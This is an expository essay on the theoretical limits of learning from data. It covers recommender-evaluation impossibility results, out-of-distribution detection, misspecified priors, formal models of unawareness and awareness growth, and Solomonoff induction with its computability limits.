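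In the simplest case, k = 1, a rating is the user's number times the film's number. Anna rates two films 2 and 4. If Ben rates the first film 3, his rating for the second must be 6. If Ben has rated nothing, his ratings could be 1 and 2, or 50 and 100, and no test on Anna's ratings can limit the error on his.

The general condition uses the k-core, the largest set of users and films in which each user has rated at least k of the films and each film has ratings from at least k of the users. Nickel proves that if any user or film lies outside the k-core, an estimate has zero chance of coming within any fixed distance of the true error. This holds for every model and every estimation method, including those that reweight the data to correct for what users choose to watch.

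On most such websites, a few users rate a great many items and most rate only a handful. If the share of users with more than k ratings falls as a power of k, Nickel's theorem limits the expected number of users for whom a test can be valid:

$$E[V]\le n\,u(k)\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here n is the number of users, α measures how fast the share falls, and u(k) is a factor that changes slowly. With figures that match Book Crossing, a public collection of book ratings, a test can be valid for every user if k is 8, but for 59% of users if k is 10, 11% if k is 20, and 0.2% if k is 100.

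Collecting more data in the same way helps very slowly. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million items, it would take at least 2 × 10²¹ ratings on average before a randomly chosen item received one. He also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings, and all of them matched the known ratings almost exactly. But on a typical unknown entry, two of the tables differed by 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair.

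The argument depends heavily on the assumption that all the tables are equally likely, which few people would accept as a description of human taste. Someone who has loved eleven westerns will probably like a twelfth. A prior that included this knowledge would rule out most of the strange tables and might make the test valid. Nickel answers that we can't then use the test to check that knowledge without arguing in a circle, which is Hume's problem again. He suggests collecting the missing ratings deliberately, much as the Hertfordshire naturalists went looking for moths, and starting with those that would enlarge the k-core.

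### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A model that can't be right everywhere might still flag inputs unlike its training data and pass them to a person, but the detector must learn what counts as unfamiliar from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no detector can learn to do this for every possible source of new inputs. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Even without overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

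Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that a lack of overlap between ordinary and OOD data isn't enough to make OOD detection learnable, even with any kind of detector allowed and no fixed limit on the number of examples. Suppose someone has seen a million dial settings between 0 and 10, and 7.0312 is not among them. They can't tell from those settings whether 7.0312 is an ordinary setting that hasn't come up yet or one that the process never produces.

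Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for inputs whose probability varies smoothly enough. They suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmarks happen to have properties like these.

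*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of the practical detectors. Many of these flag an input when the classifier is uncertain about it, or when the classifier's internal features for it are far from those of the training data. Neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. A classifier may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a familiar cat. The classifier that sorts by colour is certain about the white dog, and its internal features may also place the dog among the white cats. The paper argues that this mismatch remains even with larger models, more data, or training on examples of outliers.

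Even a perfect detector would establish only that an input was new, not that the model would get it wrong.

### Evolution's many bets

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) attributes such errors to how machine-learning researchers define their problems. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. The paper argues that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, doesn't account for Knight's uncertainty.

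In the usual set-up, the agent observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state, under rules that are the same in training and in use. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

$$G=R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots$$

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and the discount factor γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps later has a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent would accept a loss of 10,000 at that point in exchange for a gain of 1 now. Training also usually happens in separate episodes. A robot can then wear out its motors to finish each task slightly faster, because the damage doesn't carry over into the next episode. Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues object that someone still has to anticipate what might vary and put numbers on it.

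The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, holding that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a Bayesian learner can assign these probabilities only after someone has defined its hypothesis class.

Evolution doesn't require anyone to do that. Organisms vary, and each variant in effect tests a way to survive. New adaptations create unfamiliar conditions for other organisms, and variants that fail die out, whether after one generation or a million. Zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although they had not evolved there.

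The comparison probably makes evolution look better than it is, because nobody notices the species that arrived in ballast water and died. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years and still went extinct. Evolution also finds unknown unknowns only by exposing organisms to new conditions and keeping the ones that survive, so it depends on events outside past experience at least as much as an experimenter does. Its advantage is that many different kinds of organisms are alive when conditions change unexpectedly, whereas an engineer usually deploys the one model that did best in training. Lehman and colleagues see no reason why machine learning couldn't maintain a similar variety of models.

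### Familiar inputs need a prior too

Lehman and colleagues also write that there is no theoretical reason to expect a neural network to generalise sensibly far from its training data. One reply is that, without a prior, there is no theoretical reason to expect it to do so close to the training data either. Vafa and colleagues cite David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem on this point, as does Nickel. If any pattern at all could have produced the data, no learning method does better on average than another on inputs it has not seen.

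Suppose a lamp has eight switch settings, which come up at random, and a learner has seen whether the lamp lights at six of them. The other two could be on-on, on-off, off-on or off-off. If all four patterns are equally likely, any guess about the two settings gets one right on average. The six observations don't help predict them, even though all eight settings come from the same distribution. A learner that does better than this on average must have favoured some patterns over others before it saw the data.

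A classifier that does well on new photographs of black dogs does so because of its prior, and one whose prior favoured shape over colour might have got white dogs right from the same training set. Both cases depend on the prior, but they aren't equivalent, because a held-out test can check a prior only on the source of the test cases. If the model does well on held-out black dogs, the engineers know that its prior suited that source, even if they can't explain why. They can't check it on white dogs until someone supplies labelled photographs of them.

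Shortening the network's view to two positions was also a choice of prior, and it let the network learn the force law from the orbits without any new kind of data. Liu and colleagues chose two because they already knew Newton's mechanics, even though their test errors were lower with 100.

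## A disease that was not on the doctor's list

Enough observations that distinguish between the hypotheses will usually correct a prior that favours the wrong one, but they can't correct a prior that gives the true one a probability of zero. A learner can give the true hypothesis zero probability by ruling it out too firmly or by never having thought of it.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) describes a mild example of an unknown unknown. A patient knows of three diseases, A, B and C, that could explain his symptoms. Based on how common they are, he gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. His doctor then calls to say that new research has found two variants of C, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2. The patient can't apply Bayes' rule directly, because he never gave "A, B or C1" a probability.

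Piermont proposes two steps. The patient first divides C's quarter between the variants, say 1/8 each, and leaves A and B unchanged. Then he updates in the usual way, setting C2 to zero and scaling up the rest, which gives A 4/7, B 2/7 and C1 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news concerns only C. But the rule does not determine how to divide C. If the patient had thought nine in ten cases of C were C2, he would have ended with 20/31 for A, 10/31 for B and 1/31 for C1.

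The old probabilities can also place almost no limit on the new ones. Suppose the doctor had said that all three diseases have an inherited form and an acquired form, and that the patient's is inherited. This distinction divides every possibility the patient had considered, so Piermont's rule allows almost any change in the odds between A, B and C. The only requirement is that he still think impossible whatever he thought impossible before.

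C was on the patient's list all along, and he had missed only a detail of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions a more serious case, a doctor fifty years earlier who not only didn't know what the word "AIDS" meant but had never considered that such a disease might exist. If Piermont's patient really has some disease D that is on nobody's list, tests that correctly rule out B and C will leave him certain that he has A.

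### Certain of the wrong coin

A learner can become almost as certain of a falsehood even if no test rules anything out. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, and starts out thinking them equally likely. The coin's real chance of heads is 0.55, halfway between the two.

The learner will come to believe in one of the two, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence determines which. For a coin whose true chance of heads is q and a hypothesis that puts it at p, this is

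$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The divergence measures how much less probable, on a logarithmic scale, a hypothesis makes the average toss than the truth does. It is 0.0457 nats per toss from 0.55 to 0.4 (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and 0.0498 from 0.55 to 0.7. Each toss therefore adds an average of 0.0041, the difference, to the logarithm of the odds for the 0.4 coin. Over enough tosses those odds grow without limit, and the learner's belief converges on 0.4. With longer lists of coins, belief also converges on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, however badly it fits.

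After 10,000 tosses with 5,500 heads, the odds for the 0.4 coin are about 8 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The learner has updated correctly. Yet if 33 more of those tosses had been heads, the odds would be roughly even, and with 66 more the learner would be just as sure of the 0.7 coin. Chance typically moves the count by about 50 either way, so after 10,000 tosses roughly one learner in four would favour 0.7. About 95% of learners would be more than 99% sure of one of the two wrong values. It takes 100,000 tosses for 98% of them to favour 0.4.

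In the dial example, the learner that held only Law A was wrong about settings it had never tried. Here, every toss comes from the same coin under the same conditions, and the learner is wrong about the process it has been watching.

### Noticing that nothing fits

For the same reason, it doesn't need unfamiliar data to discover the problem. If the chance of heads were 0.4, 10,000 tosses should give about 4,000 heads, with a standard deviation of

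$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.4\times0.6}\approx 49$$

The actual count of 5,500 heads is 30.6 standard deviations too high for the 0.4 coin and nearly 33 too low for the 0.7 coin. Even 55 heads in the first hundred tosses would be about three standard deviations from the expected count for either coin. The odds between the two coins don't show this, because they measure only how well one coin fits relative to the other.

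Statisticians call this kind of test model checking. George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need Bayes' theorem to estimate quantities within a model, and a separate comparison of the model's predictions with the data to criticise the model itself. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a similar position in 2013. In their approach, a statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate new data sets, and looks for ways the real data differ from the simulated data.

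Like the experimenter who suspected Law A, a statistician who does this steps outside pure updating. Gelman and Shalizi accept this, and see checking as closer to Karl Popper's view that science tries to refute theories. A stricter Bayesian could object that anyone who finds 5,500 heads suspicious must already have other coins in mind, and should have put them in the class. This works very well for coins. Suppose the learner had given a probability of one in a billion to "some other fixed chance of heads, with all values equally likely". After the 10,000 tosses, that hypothesis would be favored over the 0.4 coin by more than 10¹⁸⁷ to 1. But the learner can only include alternatives that somebody can write down in advance.

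The check does not supply an alternative. A single coin with a 0.55 chance of heads would explain the count, but so would a cheat who tossed the 0.4 coin 5,000 times and then the 0.7 coin 5,000 times, for an expected total of 2,000 + 3,500 = 5,500 heads. The order of the tosses would reveal the switch, but only if someone thought to look at it. If he picked one of the two coins at random before every toss, no record of heads and tails could distinguish the two coins from a single 0.55 coin. A check can also miss a bad misfit. For example, a coin that gave 40% heads overall, but in long streaks, would pass any test based on the total.

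### A theorem against unawareness

Economists have asked whether their usual models of knowledge can even represent someone who is missing a possibility.

These models start with a set of states, which are complete descriptions of how the world might be, written Ω. An event is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that event E has happened, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E, and ¬ before a set means all the other states. Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms:

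- **Plausibility**, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- **KU introspection**, K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E specifically, though she may know that she is unaware of something.
- **AU introspection**, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

All three seem reasonable for the doctor who has never thought of AIDS. Together they imply

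$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K\neg K(U(E))=\neg K(\Omega)$$

The first step is AU introspection. The second applies plausibility to her unawareness, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of AIDS. By KU introspection, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of AIDS" is true in every state. In this model it is therefore the same event as "it is raining or it isn't", so the doctor doesn't know something that is true whatever happens.

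Anyone who knows every tautology is therefore aware of everything. Dropping that assumption doesn't help much. If a person who knows an event also knows everything it implies, then being unaware of even one thing means she knows nothing. If we assume only that she knows the obvious tautologies about things she is aware of, then being unaware of even one thing means she knows nothing and is unaware of everything.

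The theorem seems to imply that a perfect learner, which by definition knows every tautology, can't have missed a possibility, but Dekel and colleagues blame the model. It uses the same states to describe how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be, yet someone who has missed a possibility should have less complete descriptions than the economist modelling her. Dekel and colleagues sketch a repair that adds "subjective" states, in which "the patient has AIDS" is neither true nor false.

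Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem doesn't establish its headline claim. The proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state, but the arguments for them concern only real situations. A model may include some states just to represent what a person believes. An economist might include states with irrational traders, for example, because the rational traders suspect each other of irrationality. Dekel and colleagues let the laws of logic fail in states of this kind, so it is unclear why their own axioms should hold there. One of the axioms has to fail in some state. The usual way to model the doctor not knowing something is to include a state in which it is false. To model her not knowing that she doesn't know she is unaware of AIDS, the economist must therefore include a state in which she does know she is unaware of AIDS,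 which KU introspection rules out. Fritz and Lederman give a standard model with three states in which the person knows every tautology, all three axioms hold in the real state, and she is still unaware of something there.

They also prove a stronger impossibility result of their own. They assume that anyone aware of "not E" is aware of E, and that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both parts. These assumptions are common in the field, and they rule out partial unawareness even if they hold only in the real state. The event E is the same set of states as "E and a tautology", so a person aware of E is also aware of the tautology, and therefore of its negation, which is a contradiction. A contradiction is the same set of states as "a contradiction and F" for any event F, so the person is aware of every event.

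Fritz and Lederman reject the second assumption for two kinds of awareness: attending to something, and having the concepts to think of it. A person with no concept of a black hole can still think about there both being and not being a sheep, which in these models is the same event as there both being and not being a black hole. Fritz and Lederman are more willing to accept the assumption for a third kind of awareness, the ability to work a sentence out. A perfect learner has no trouble working sentences out, and presumably none with attention, but it could still lack a concept.

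Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, offers another way out. He keeps the first half of plausibility but drops the second half for events the person could not know in any state. Her own unawareness of E is such an event, so the chain of inclusions fails at its second step. Holliday compares the original axiom to assuming that a student who is aware of one number must be aware of every number from which it can be calculated. He also describes the model economists now use most often, by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in which people can be aware of coarse descriptions of the world but not finer ones.

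So there are several consistent ways to model a reasoner who makes no logical errors but has still missed something. The theorem remains useful because it shows which assumptions implicitly give her the complete list of possibilities.

### Making room for a new disease

Suppose the doctor does think of the missing disease. How should her probabilities change?

One answer is to reserve some probability from the start for a catch-all, "something I have not thought of". But to update on a test result, the doctor needs to know how probable that result is under the catch-all. Suppose she gives A 0.6, B 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1, and the result has a probability of 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. If the result's probability under the catch-all is also 0.01, the catch-all falls to about 8%. If it is 0.5, the catch-all rises to about 81%. She can tell that A and B are now equally likely, because comparing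 them doesn't involve the catch-all, but she has no obvious way to choose between 8% and 81%. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that nobody could reliably assess how probable a result is under a catch-all.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. Someone who receives a wrapped book may have thought only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, it is probably something else. Physicists who know how many past theories have failed have a reason to expect their own to fail too. De Canson adds that plenty of ordinary hypotheses are just as hard to assess. The butterflies support the first point, because Good's formula gave the probability of "a species not in my record" from the counts alone. They do less for the likelihoods. Corbet never needed to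 know how probable an unknown species would make some other observation, which is exactly what the doctor needs. The catch-all may be no worse in kind than other vague hypotheses, but she still has to put a number on it.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that needs no catch-all. When a new possibility turns up, the ratios between the old ones stay the same:

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

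Here P is the probability before the new possibility is added and P⁺ is the probability after. If the doctor gave A 0.6 and B 0.4, and now gives D 0.1, then A becomes 0.54 and B becomes 0.36. This rule is called Reverse Bayesianism. The name fits because if she later ruled out D, ordinary updating would take her back to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give D.

Keeping the old ratios works well when the new possibility is simply another rival. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it fails when the new possibility bears on the old ones. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship,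 so the ratio between them has to change. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists could not have kept their old odds on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion once they learned of Einstein's special relativity.

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) presents a problem that seems to defeat any purely formal rule. You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If every old ratio stays the same, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally likely, which gives the other tenant a probability of zero.

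The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let the probability of "a tenant" rise, for example with 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant. Now suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, all of it on the lion. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equally likely, so Stonehenge's share should come from the lion alone, for example with 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. The two cases have the same logical structure and starting probabilities but need different answers.

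Mahtani concludes that you had some attitude to the new possibility before you thought of it. Suppose the singer shouts something that reveals he is a second tenant. You would be mildly surprised if this were your first visit to what looks like communal housing, but astonished if you had known the cosy flat and both its occupants for years. Something in your mind must explain the difference, even though you hadn't thought of another tenant in either case. If it is a probability you held all along, ordinary updating may be enough whenever new evidence brings the possibility to mind. She doesn't claim that this covers radically new concepts.

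Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, adds a case in which a person splits one possibility on her list. She thinks that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and she gives each a probability of 1/3 because she has no evidence favoring any of them. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. She may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as she would have if she had known of them from the start. That raises "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2, which breaks the rule. The case is less convincing than Mahtani's, because splitting the conservatives instead would have raised "conservative" to 1/2, even though she has learned nothing about how common either group is. Pettigrew answers that we have no reason to trust the original three-way division either.

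He also applies six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating to awareness growth. All six support the same way of responding to new evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth. One permits any new probabilities, one imposes modest limits, and one is implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to a new possibility much less than our response to new evidence. The rule still has defenders, and de Canson counts Joe Roussos among them. She reports that Roussos, Mahtani and Pettigrew all think its success depends on how one represents the growth in awareness.

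De Canson proposes to represent all of it as refinement, meaning that a person splits a possibility she already had. Anyone who gives probabilities to "novel" and "poetry" must also give one to "neither", the catch-all. When the recipient of the book first hears of short stories, she splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view, a doctor who had started with 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.10 for "neither" could move 0.06 from "neither" to D, leaving 0.04 in "neither" and the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

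Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "something else" has a clear meaning for someone who can't say what the full range of possibilities is. They accept that people sometimes think in such terms but see no proof that rationality requires it. De Canson's view explains how a learner with a complete list can still discover something, because the list covers every possibility but only coarsely. However, that kind of completeness is easy to achieve. The list "A, B or something else" covers every possible disease, but it would not have helped anyone in 1948 to recognise AIDS.

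### New hypotheses from old data

The person who thought of the surprise party supplied no new data, since he had seen nothing at the house. John Earman, whom de Canson quotes, lists idle speculation and dreams as sources of new possibilities, along with new observations. Thought alone can add a hypothesis, and existing data may then be enough to support it. Once someone proposes a 0.55 chance of heads, the old 10,000 tosses favour it over 0.4 by about 10¹⁹⁸ to 1. Mercury's drift supported general relativity in the same way.

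However, a hypothesis made to fit the data will fit them even if it is wrong. "This coin was bound to land in exactly the order that it did" gives the record a probability of 1, while the 0.55 coin gives it about 3 × 10⁻²⁹⁸⁹. A learner that had considered such hypotheses beforehand would not be fooled. If it had spread its belief evenly over the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, the one that occurred would have started with too little probability to overtake the 0.55 coin. Someone who invents the hypothesis afterwards has no prior from before the tosses, and may be tempted to choose a generous one. New tosses are a good remedy, and they can be of the same coin under the same conditions. If the inventor has to predict the next ten in order, he has at best about 1 chance in 400 of getting them all right by luck.

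Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they have considered. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time already supported well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including those of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have well-supported rivals that no one has thought of.

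That inference treats a few varied past surprises as a sample of future ones, and today's much larger scientific community may search the possibilities more thoroughly. The historical claim is more secure, and it is enough to show that an unknown unknown can be found without new observations. In Stanford's cases, scientists already had the observations, but nobody had thought of the hypothesis that would have explained them.

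A perfect learner would not necessarily do better, because hypotheses outside its class don't follow from those inside it. In the cases Mahtani describes, it might already have the missing possibility, since it would have thought of everything it had any disposition to believe. Otherwise, its designer has to give it a way to generate new hypotheses, or a class large enough that it never needs new ones, such as a class containing every computable hypothesis.

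## A predictor that considers every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor with such a class in 1964, and Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970. The predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, and before each bit it gives a probability to each of the two possible values. The bits can encode any observation that a computer can store. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that questions about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven are also questions about how a sequence continues.

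### Building the predictor

A hypothesis here is a law for the whole sequence. It gives every finite string x a probability μ(x), the chance that the sequence begins with x. These probabilities must fit together:

$$\mu(\text{empty string})=1,\qquad \mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$$

Mathematicians call such a law a measure. The measure for a fair coin gives each string of t bits a probability of 2^(−t). The measure for a deterministic law gives probability 1 to every beginning of one particular sequence and 0 to all other strings. A measure μ is computable if some program can calculate the probability μ(x) of any string x to any desired precision.

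Programs are finite strings of symbols, so there is a numbered list of all computable measures, μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Each gets a positive weight wᵢ, which is its prior probability, and the weights sum to at most 1. The predictor uses the weighted mixture

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

and gives the next bit b the probability ξ(xb)/ξ(x). As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains, this is the same as averaging the predictions of all the laws and adjusting their weights by Bayes' rule after every bit.

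Most of what follows would work with any positive weights, but the usual choice favours laws with short descriptions. It gives each law the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the law's shortest program in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. These weights sum to at most 1, because 2^(−ℓ) is the chance of producing a particular ℓ-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and the same tosses can't produce two different programs.

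The forum post *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives the example of a law under which the Sun ceases to exist on June 1. The program for this law needs an exception for that date, so it is longer than the program for the same law without the exception. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the law starts out about a million times less probable. In the dial example, Law B needs an exception above 10, so a predictor that favors shorter programs would initially prefer Law A.

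### A budget for mistakes

The predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. It loses 1 bit when q is 1/2, about 6.6 bits when q is 1/100, and nothing when q is 1. The probabilities that a law μ gives to the successive bits of a string x multiply to μ(x), so the law's total loss on x is −log₂ μ(x). Likewise, the predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ ξ(x).

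The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)-\bigl(-\log_2\mu_i(x)\bigr)\le-\log_2 w_i$$

The left side is the predictor's excess loss, or how much worse it has done than law i. This excess never exceeds minus the logarithm of law i's weight on any sequence, however long, whether or not law i is true.

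Suppose the true law is deterministic and has weight 2^(−100), so its shortest program is 100 bits long, about twelve characters of text. The true law has zero loss, so the predictor's total loss is at most 100 bits. The predictor loses at least 1 bit each time it assigns the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most 100 times. It can assign the actual next bit a probability of 1% or less at most 15 times, and 90% or less at most 657 times.

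The bound also holds for random processes. When the real coin came up heads 55% of the time, the learner that considered only the 0.4 and 0.7 coins had lost about 660 bits more than the true law after 10,000 tosses, and the gap would have kept growing. If the shortest program for the 0.55 coin is 40 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most 40 bits more than the true law over any number of tosses, without needing anything from outside the process.

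A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that if a computable law generates the data, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, so there is no need to plan for sequences where they don't.

### When the mistakes come

The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a 60-bit program prints a simple pattern forever, while the true law is a 100-bit program that prints the same pattern for a million bits and reverses every bit after that. Until the change, both programs predict the same bits, so the odds stay at 2^40 (about a trillion) to 1 in favour of the shorter one. If no other hypothesis has noticeable weight, the predictor gives the first reversed bit a probability of about one in a trillion. It loses 40 bits at that step and then puts nearly all its weight on the true law.

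The mistake occurs exactly where the new regime begins. Neither more computation nor more data from before the change could have prevented it, because no observation from that period distinguishes the two programs. The true law was among the predictor's hypotheses all along, yet the predictor was confident in a wrong prediction, and its own probabilities gave it no reason to expect the error.

The term "distribution shift" has no strict meaning here, though an engineer might use it to describe the reversal. The guarantee behind a held-out test assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed, meaning drawn separately from one source. Solomonoff's predictor does not assume this. Each of its hypotheses covers the whole sequence, including any changes along the way, and in the example one law produced the bits both before and after the reversal.

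The worry about unknown unknowns remains, because all the heavily weighted hypotheses can still be wrong at the same time. The bound also counts every mistake equally, while people care far more about some than others. A forecaster who is wrong about drizzle 99 times and about a collapsing dam once has stayed within a limit of 100 mistakes. A false hypothesis could even agree with the true one wherever errors are harmless and differ only where they do harm.

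The budget is small only if the whole law is short. If the world contains a thousand unrelated changes and each takes 40 bits to describe, the budget grows by 40,000 bits. The predictor can then be badly wrong at every one of them.

### Worlds that no program can produce

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish. A device that could do this is called a halting oracle. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) described such devices as a blind spot of Solomonoff's method, because it gives a probability of zero to any particular sequence that no program can produce. The reader added that every computable method shares this blind spot and that nothing in known physics seems to be uncomputable.

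The loss bound offers some protection even if the world is uncomputable, because it holds on every sequence. Every computable method of prediction corresponds to one of the laws on the list, so in any world the predictor does at most a fixed number of bits worse than any given computable method. Sterkenburg considers this a more promising claim than convergence to the truth, because it restricts the methods we might use rather than nature. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that the limits on what statisticians can compute needn't apply to nature.

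But the mixture is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Given any computable predictor p, a program can calculate the probabilities that p gives to 0 and 1 at each step, and write down a bit to which p gives no more than one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but p never learns it. It loses at least 1 bit at every step, while the program that wrote the sequence loses none. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

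Levin's version is meant to avoid that problem by lengthening the list. It adds programs that may stop producing output without warning, so the probabilities a hypothesis gives to x0 and x1, the two continuations of a string x, can add up to less than the probability it gave x. A computer can approximate these probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise, but nobody can tell how far the estimates are from the true values. The longer list has the advantage of including its own mixture.

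A prediction, however, is one such probability divided by another. When both estimates are rising, their ratio can rise or fall, and Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate all the predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. If some program could, we could use it to build a sequence by giving the predictor 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passes one half. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns the sequence of all 1s. We would then give it a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half just before a 0 infinitely often, which contradicts its ability to learn every computable sequence.

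Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that Levin's version can also fail on random sequences. With some choices of weights, its predictions don't settle at one half on at least one sequence that counts as random for a fair coin. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the result to many other computable laws. The sequences on which the predictor fails still have total probability zero.

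A real user also has to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can determine this, the user can't carry out the procedure.

### A world that contains the learner

A perfect learner has no limit on computation, so it could run the mixture, but it would then be missing from every world it considers possible, because a computable world can't contain a device that does something uncomputable. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue noted that more computing power only moves the problem up a level. In a universe with computers powerful enough to run Solomonoff's method, the learner should also consider explanations that need such computers, and its list doesn't include them. Sterkenburg confirms that the diagonal arguments repeat at every level of the standard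 hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

This matters when predictions affect what happens. A published forecast of a bank run, for example, may start one. Someone who reads each forecast and does the opposite is carrying out Putnam's construction. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, finds it unreasonable that Solomonoff's method doesn't expect to be running on a computer, since anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of that universe.

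*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose its actions. AIXI treats its own behaviour as separate from the environment it predicts. The paper's embedded agent instead considers whole universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions along with its observations. It can then use what it learns about itself to predict others. If it is playing against an exact copy of itself, its own choice is strong evidence of what the copy will choose.

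Two such agents must each consider worlds that contain the other, which has beliefs about the first. To keep this consistent, Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. It answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer from an ordinary oracle wrong. The reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

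Meulemans and colleagues use this device to define a class of universes that includes every computable one and also those that contain their own agents. They call the requirement that the true universe be in the class a "grain of truth", which is another name for realizability. When this requirement holds, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities even while other agents learn and change, and the data need not be independent and identically distributed. This fixes the problem of the missing learner. But no computer can fully implement a reflective oracle, and convergence still depends on the true universe being in the class.

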